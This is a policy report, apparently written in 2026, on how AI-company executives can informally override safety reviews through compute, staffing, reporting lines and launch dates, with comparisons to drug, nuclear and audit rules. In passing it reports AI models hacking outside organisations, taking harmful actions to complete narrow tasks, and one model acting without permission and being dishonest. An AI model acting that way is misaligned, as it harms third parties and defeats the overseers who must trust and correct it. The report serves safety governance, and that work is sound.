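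Setting a launch date is normal planning, and companies set most dates before they have evidence about a model's dangers. Whether the date overrides the review depends on what executives do when the evidence arrives. If the reviewer reports that the required tests need two more weeks and the executives launch on the original date anyway, they have overridden the review, even though nobody made a new decision about it. A company can also know about a likely shortfall when it sets the date, for example if reviews take a month and it plans to launch in two weeks without any way to speed up the reviews.

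### Reviewers who ask for too much

Executives have good reason to be sceptical when safety reviewers ask for more resources. A reviewer sees the dangers of one model, while an executive also sees other uses for the same chips, such as serving customers, medical research or a different safety project. Somebody has to weigh these against each other, and a reviewer whose job is to look for danger is badly placed to do it.

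In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that the heads of government bureaus try to enlarge their budgets, and often succeed because the legislature funding a bureau knows less than the bureau does about what its work costs. The bureau can make an all-or-nothing offer of a programme and its budget. The legislature accepts if the programme seems better than nothing, even when a smaller one would have been better still.

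Suppose the first day of testing a model is worth 100 to a company, each further day is worth 5 less than the one before, and every day costs 60. The ninth day is worth 60, so the company should pay for no more than nine. But 17 days together are worth 1,020, which is also what they cost. A safety unit that persuaded executives to choose between 17 days and none could get almost twice as many days as are worth paying for, and the last would be worth only 20. Refusing such a request would be good management, and it might even help safety if the chips were used to test another model.

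Safety reviewers probably have less power to inflate their requests than Niskanen's bureaus. Executives can offer nine days when reviewers ask for 17, and developers who use the same chips can tell executives what a test costs. But reviewers know more about what a test is likely to find, so they can still exaggerate its value.

Niskanen's argument also assumes that the paymaster values the work correctly. This is doubtful when most of the harm from a defective model would fall on other people. If each day of testing in the example were worth half as much to the company as to the public, the first day would be worth 50 to the company. It would refuse to pay 60 for even one day, while the public would want nine. A safety unit that overstated its needs might then bring testing closer to the right amount, but only by luck, and the overstatement would damage the trust on which its veto partly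 depends.

Exaggeration also hurts honest reviewers. If executives expect it, they may routinely halve requests. An experienced reviewer who needs 3,000 test runs then asks for 6,000, but a newcomer with the same need asks for 3,000 and gets 1,500. That is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, but not 1 in 1,000. Nobody intended the shortfall, and nobody senior will know about it unless the newcomer complains. This is less likely to happen if requests state the failure rate the tests must rule out, because executives can then check the arithmetic instead of guessing how much a request is padded.

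### The same levers, used for safety

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also used their control over staff, compute and launch dates to strengthen safety work in 2026. These decisions can reduce risk no matter who made them. But they are evidence of strong safety authority only if someone could have forced an unwilling executive to make them, or could now stop an executive from reversing them.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. It had admitted a month earlier that its models had hacked outside organisations, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the transfers began in April, before that admission. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes the engineers as redirected, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after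 recent cyber incidents* describes them as seconded. If they are on loan, they will presumably return to their product teams and may still depend on product managers for promotion.

Anthropic went further at the end of November. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, inference and pre-training (the initial stage of a model's training). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

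Giving up senior developers is a substantial sacrifice, and roughly the opposite of what Credit Suisse did to its risk teams. But most of these people seem to be building protections, not judging whether they are good enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to the models' behaviour, including their willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Security engineers can fix the first problem but not the second. A company could move 250 people this way without adding anyone to the team that reviews models for release, even though that team would have more safeguards to test.

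Anthropic also moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said publicly that no incident had prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An extendable delay is more protective than a fixed start date because training waits until the company is satisfied.

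A slower pace can help reviewers even if their budget doesn't increase. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that prevention could keep up. In the queue example, if requests fall from eight a month to six, the average time to finish a review drops from half a month to a quarter of a month.

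Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay would forgo about as much progress on such tasks as a 12-week delay would have a year before.

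ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares, which had started trading 11 days earlier, rose by 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. The rise may have had other causes, but if investors welcomed the delay, the decision to delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when safety was very expensive.

### A two-week wait

Anthropic also plans to experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it would not let the model help with research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

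A guaranteed two-week wait protects reviewers' time, but executives can still limit the testing by controlling the compute. If each chip completes three eight-hour runs a day, 1,000 chips could complete 42,000 runs in two weeks, enough to rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 14,000. With 100 chips, reviewers could rule out only a rate of about 1 in 1,400.

The wait also has an exemption for work on security, alignment and safety, which employees may do with a model once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. This makes sense, since a better model may be better at finding flaws in other models. But the line between safety work and other work is hard to enforce. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, and it probably also makes the model a better research assistant. Whoever decides which projects count as safety work could shorten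 the wait considerably without changing the rule, which would be an informal override.

Anthropic postponed several launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Outsiders can't easily assess such delays unless the company had published its original launch dates.

Pausing tests for safety reasons can reduce review. CNA reports that after the summer's incidents, Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. That was sensible, because such evaluations had let models attack real systems. But if a company launched a model while its hacking tests were suspended, the reviewer would have as little evidence as if executives had cut the budget for those tests. Such a pause works only if the company also delays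 the launches that depend on the tests.

### Authority or discretion

OpenAI's head of safety systems cited GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses in honesty and its tendency to act without permission as reasons for dropping it. The decision was still at leadership's discretion, because the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Even when leadership follows the group's advice exactly, it could decide differently next time without breaking a rule. OpenAI also probably gave up less than usual by dropping Astra, because the model's predecessor was still so new.

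OpenAI executives can undo some compute decisions more easily than others. To get back the chips used for monitoring, an executive would have to relax the rule that requires monitoring, and many employees would notice. But the extra computing power that OpenAI gave to studying how its models reason could return to product work in the next budget. The Superalignment team's allocation similarly depended on a quarterly decision.

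The best evidence of strong safety authority would be a refusal that held even though the chief executive wanted to go ahead. Anthropic's November steps do not appear to be such a refusal. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to "formalize" them over time, which implies that Anthropic had not fully formalized them. The Responsible Scaling Officer could presumably object to an early start, but a chief executive who decides in November to wait until January has considerable influence over whether the company is satisfied in January.

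Employees may have had more influence than the officers or the formal rules. More than 1,100 people at four AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan reports that some in the industry saw the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer as a direct result of the letter. If they were right, employees got training paused without having a veto. However, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the letter, so the companies may have needed little pressure to pause.

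Amodei's theory of competition gives executives another reason to keep voluntary promises. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become interested in the practice. If so, breaking a promise could make it harder to hire. This incentive resembles the relational contracts that Baker and colleagues describe and has the same limitation, because it restrains a company only where recruits can see what it is doing. People who join because of a pledge may take years to find out whether the company kept it.

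Outsiders often can't see enough to tell whether a decision was an override. On 19 August, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, if the first was about a general halt and the second about particular kinds of training, but a reader in mid-August would have had the wrong impression. The evaluators now embedded at AI companies could help, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property.

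People on both sides of the argument regard voluntary slowdowns as a stopgap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common "until shared safety bars are established". Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against relying on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

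In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who should set the pace and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The November delay partly answers the suspicion that this call was self-interested, because Anthropic slowed its own training without waiting for its rivals. But it doesn't settle who decides. If a rival releases a stronger model in January while Anthropic's safety work is still unfinished, the company will have a strong commercial reason to declare itself satisfied. Extending the delay then would be much better evidence of safety authority than the original six weeks, especially if the officer had insisted on it.

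## Rules that tie resources and time to the veto

Executives can withdraw a voluntary promise of chips, staff or time once it becomes expensive. Rules in some industries make this harder by giving reviewers resources or protection along with a right to refuse. Nobody wrote these rules with AI in mind, but together they cover all four levers.

| Lever | Rule | Who enforces it | How a company could evade it |
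|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (or other test equipment) | US drug makers must make adequate laboratories available to their quality unit | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Call a weak laboratory adequate |
| Staff | The board approves the budget and resource plan for internal audit | The board, plus an outside assessor every five years | Persuade the board to approve too little |
| Reporting lines | The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit | The same | Keep control of the auditor's pay |
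| Launch dates | Quality staff in the US nuclear industry must have enough independence from cost and schedule | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Press them informally |

### A right to refuse, and a laboratory

Under the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a drug manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" every ingredient, container, label and finished drug. The unit can also review production records to check that any errors were fully investigated. The same rule requires that the unit have access to adequate testing laboratories, according to LabCE's *Quality Control Unit*.

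The unit has to approve each product, so a batch it hasn't had time to test remains unapproved. A shortage of equipment therefore delays sales, which gives managers a reason to pay for the laboratory. The unit must also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by outsourcing production.

"Adequate" is about as vague as the "sufficient resources" in Anthropic's policy. But an FDA inspector can reject a drug company's idea of what is adequate, while the outsiders who review Anthropic's risk reports can only comment. The inspector also has an easier job, because chemists know how to measure the active ingredient in a tablet, while nobody has a complete list of the tests a new AI model needs.

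### Independence from the schedule

US rules for nuclear plants address the equivalent of launch dates. People who check quality must report to a level of management that gives them enough authority and freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as reproduced in TECO-Westinghouse's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B*. Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* shows that this requirement applies to companies both while they are applying for a licence and after they receive one. Applicants must also set up their quality programme as early as practicable, so that checking starts before the work is nearly finished.

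The rule lets a manager set a deadline and press people to meet it, but once the deadline conflicts with safety, the checkers must be free to ignore it. At an AI company, the rule would probably bar the head of safety from reporting to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

But someone first needs evidence that the schedule conflicts with safety, and a fully independent reviewer with only 100 chips may never find anything to object to. An AI reviewer would need both the protection for its judgement that the nuclear rule gives and the protection for the means of reaching that judgement that the drug rule gives.

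### A board that approves the budget

Internal auditors check their own employer, much as AI safety reviewers do. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the head of internal audit to assess whether the auditors have enough resources and to tell the board the effects of any shortage. The board is supposed to approve the audit budget and resource plan, discuss at least once a year whether there are enough auditors with the right skills, and meet the head of audit without management present.

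The standards also list situations that may impair an audit team's independence, including pressure from management to change a finding and a budget cut that leaves the team unable to do the job its charter describes. The budget criterion comes close to the shortfall standard for an informal override, and an auditor can apply it without proving anyone's motive.

If AI companies had the same rule, the safety officer whose tests shrank from three weeks to four days would have to tell the board that the shorter tests could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 400, while the full three weeks could have ruled out rates above 1 in 21,000. The directors could still accept the shorter tests after hearing this.

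The standards leave several ways out:

- The board only gives "input" on the head auditor's pay, so management can still punish an auditor who goes over its head.
- The board's duties are "essential conditions", which a company can drop if the head auditor agrees that they are unnecessary and documents the reasons and the substitutes. An auditor who disagrees can record that the team doesn't meet the standards, and the outside assessor can see that record. Agreeing is easier.
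- In an organisation with no governing body, the chief and senior managers can count as the "board".
- Auditors may depart from a requirement in exceptional cases if they find another way to achieve its aim and document why. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-Way Mapping* gives limited resources as a common reason, so the shortage that the rules are meant to prevent can also excuse a breach of them.

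An independent assessor must check conformity at least once every five years. Two organisations can't assess each other, though three or more may do so in rotation. An AI company may release and retire several generations of models between assessments. The standards belong to a professional body, but governments can give them more force. UK public bodies switched to them in April 2025, and the main change was adding the essential conditions, according to *Public Sector Internal Audit Standards* (2025).

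### Spotting a programme that exists only on paper

American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat its misconduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) instructs them to find out whether it is a "paper program", and suggests questions that cover most of the forms of control described in this report. Prosecutors can ask whether the company has refused compliance staff resources and on what grounds, how many of those staff have left, and whether their level of experience has changed. They can also ask who reviews the staff's performance, whether senior managers attend their meetings with directors, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns.

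Two of the questions would suit AI companies especially well. One is whether the company spends much more on technology for finding business than for detecting risks. The other is whether it has checked that its commercial targets are achievable if everyone follows the rules. For an AI company, that would mean checking whether reviewers could finish the required tests before a launch date.

The guidance sets no fixed threshold for adequate resources, since the right amount depends on a company's size and risks. It also matters mainly after prosecutors suspect a crime, and launching a poorly tested model may not be one. Still, executives who expect these questions have a reason to write down why they refused a request, and a board or an auditor could use that record long before any prosecution.

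### What AI companies have to do

The rules for AI range from statutes to ideas in essays.

| Measure | Status | What it offers reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding law | Disclosure of safety procedures and tests |
| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California | Agreement with state officials | A board committee that can halt a release |
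| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but linked to binding law | Adequate staff, compute and time |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors or evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Outsiders with access to models and some staff |
| Safety case before training continues | OpenAI's proposal | Developers must make the case for safety |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal | Time to study a new model |

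The state laws reflect an approach Amodei described in June 2026. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and legislators would use what they learned to write more precise rules later. Disclosure can expose a company that promises three weeks of testing and does only four days, but it doesn't require the company to promise more than four days. Mowshowitz worries that companies could game risk reports, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its main policy. A company with two such documents could keep its stricter promises in the one that no state enforces.

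The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers resources more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people responsible for risk adequate staff, money and computing power, and to giving evaluators adequate time. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces for these models. "Adequate" and "appropriate" are as open to interpretation here as elsewhere, but a regulator can ask a company to justify its reading of them.

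The undertakings OpenAI gave the two attorneys general when it restructured in 2025 preserve the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. They also require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. But dividing up chips looks like a budget question. If managers settle it in a quarterly review, the directors may never hear of it, and so never apply their duty to put the mission first. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes far enough, the state may be able to obtain internal records of decisions about chips.

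The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Such an assessment could cover whether reviewers have enough chips, but a company could also limit it to how well a filter works. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the oversight is voluntary and that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see.

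### Evaluators on the company's terms

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outsiders access on quite different terms. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, and may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

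OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside the company for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Assessors can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what they are studying. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

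Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This may be the most important restriction for anyone looking for informal overrides. An evaluator with the model and its code can discover that the model is dangerous, but needs the messages, the budget or a forthcoming employee to learn that an executive refused the reviewers' request for chips. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

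Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI did agree that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers find out if Apollo runs short of time or access.

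Evaluators can also run short of resources. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI. If all three worked there eight hours a day, they had about seven minutes between them for each of the roughly 1,200 agents. According to Mother Jones, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. Employee-level access gives the six researchers an employee's volume of documents to read, and he thinks the real test is whether the number of researchers grows with the models' abilities.

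Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, unlike some nonprofits. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A levy on all AI companies, distributed by a third party, would remove this dependence, but it would need a law or an industry agreement.

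### Waiting periods and the burden of proof

Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's partisan account of his essay. Anthropic already holds itself to a 14-day wait.

A minimum wait guarantees time but doesn't shift the burden of proof. Suppose studying a new model would take one reviewer 180 days, and reviewers can split the work evenly.

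| Reviewers | Time needed | Model starts work after a fixed 60-day wait | Model starts work when the review is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 days | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| 3 | 60 days | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| 2 | 90 days | Day 60, with a third of the review undone | Day 90 |

Under the fixed wait, an executive who cuts the team from six reviewers to two saves four salaries and loses no time. If the model must instead wait until the review is finished, the same cut delays it by 60 days. If each day of delay costs $1 million, the cut costs $60 million, which gives the executive a strong reason to keep all six reviewers. A law could also combine the two rules, so that the model waits at least 60 days and until the review is finished. The executive could then cut the team to three without lengthening the wait, but cutting it to two would lengthen it.

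The power to extend the wait is meant to provide this second condition. But if the wait ends when the agency does nothing, an understaffed agency will let models through for the same reason an overworked patent examiner lets applications through. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects instead that Amodei's plan contains no safeguard against the officials who would hold such power. He also thinks that if the rules covered only the leading labs, which can afford large legal teams, those labs would write them and shut out newcomers.

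Three other proposals differ in who must prove what. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations and would let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The government would presumably have to identify the risk first. The framework went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

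The Associated Press reports that in November, Amodei went further and proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Above the threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards had kept up. But weak tests make it less likely that anyone will find that a model has crossed the threshold, so executives would have a reason to fund tests of safeguards and underfund tests of capability. Treating a model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise, as OpenAI has sometimes done, would close this loophole.

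OpenAI's proposal would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. An executive who underfunds that work would get a worse safety case and a longer pause. This gives executives a reason to fund the work only if someone outside line management decides whether the safety case is good enough, since executives who can accept their own don't need a strong one. The proposal seems underdeveloped on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's earlier federal proposal, found that the earlier proposal specified limits on state laws far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

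### Quotas, needs and minimum times

A rule on resources can set aside a fixed share for safety review, base the allocation on what a review needs, or set a minimum time for the review. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was a fixed share, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

A quota is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it may not match the number of launches. If each review takes 0.1% of a company's yearly compute, a 1% quota for reviewers covers exactly ten launches a year. With 15 launches, each review gets only two-thirds of the compute it needs. With five, half the quota is spare, which may tempt executives to count other work towards it.

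A budget based on need grows and shrinks with the number of launches. The internal audit standards suggest this method, in which the head auditor compares available resources with what the planned audits require. For AI, the plan would state a failure rate to rule out, so whoever chooses that rate also sets the budget. An executive who changes the target from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 cuts the number of test runs required by 90%, and the review still meets its plan. It would be safer for the board to approve the target, for reviewers to work out the resources it requires, and for executives to supply them or report the shortfall.

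Minimum review periods protect the work that more compute can't speed up, such as arguing about an odd result, but managers can easily undermine them through staffing. Six reviewers working for thirty days provide 180 reviewer-days, but if a manager lends four of them to another project for that time, the review gets 60. A minimum set in reviewer-days would be harder to evade than one set in calendar days, provided the company can't relabel engineers as reviewers.

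The three rules can work together. A needs-based budget suits testing before a decision, and a quota suits long-term safety research. A minimum time then protects reviewers when someone has underestimated the need, and it should be short enough that reviewers with an easy case don't sit idle.

### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can look for a starved review without deciding whether a model is safe. The figures below are for an invented company.

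| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource requests refused | 2 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 2 | 4 |
| Days from the final model version to the decision | 15 | 4 |
| Required tests finished before the decision | 98% | 70% |
| Reviewers who left | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Launches stopped or changed | 2 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Who sets the head reviewer's pay | Board committee | Head of products |

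The refusal rate fell from 20% to zero, perhaps because reviewers had given up asking. They made far fewer requests that year, even though their workload doubled. An auditor should count requests as well as refusals, and ask reviewers in private what they wanted but didn't request. Executives can also disguise a refusal by deferring a decision until after the launch, so a request still open on launch day should count as refused.

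The share of required tests finished before the decision fell to 70%. It should have stayed high if good automation was the reason reviews per reviewer doubled. This share is probably the most useful number in the table because it measures the review against the company's own policy, which makes it hard to dismiss.

Developers could harmlessly shorten the gap between the final model version and the decision by giving reviewers earlier versions to study, or lengthen it on paper by calling a version final and then changing it. The auditor should measure the gap from the last change that could affect a test result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on this number alone: some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before it has a final version. An auditor would therefore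 also want the number of days between first internal use and the first review.

No single figure proves an override, but in the invented company several indicators got worse in the year the head of products took control of the head reviewer's pay. That is a good reason for an auditor to read some emails. The auditor could also pick a few launches at random and trace each one from the first request for chips to the final signature. The selection would have to stay secret beforehand, because staff could otherwise take more care with the chosen launches.

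Companies may resist publishing such numbers. Anthropic says it can't freely share compute and training information, because some of it is commercially sensitive. But most of the measures in the table are ratios or dates that reveal little about a company's chips or methods. If even a ratio would reveal too much, an embedded evaluator could check it and publish only whether the company met its own policy.

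### Whether such rules work

There is little evidence that these rules change decisions. The nuclear and drug rules bind whole industries, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar plants without them. A good safety record in either industry could also come from licensing, lawsuits or better engineering.

The evidence on reporting lines is better. The bank studies favour a risk officer who reports to the board, although the directors' own caution could explain the result. The recovery in the Dallas thrift district suggests that restoring reviewers can work quickly, but an emergency decision restored them, not a minimum staffing rule. The drug and patent studies support a minimum review time only indirectly, because reviewers might waste the extra days.

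Embedded evaluators have produced one early result, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic announced its training delay a few weeks later, but Amodei gave a higher standard of safety as the reason, so there is little reason to credit METR's report with the delay. The estimate shows that outsiders with access can publish something important about how a company works, as well as about its models. To report that an executive had refused reviewers the chips they needed, they would have to see the request.
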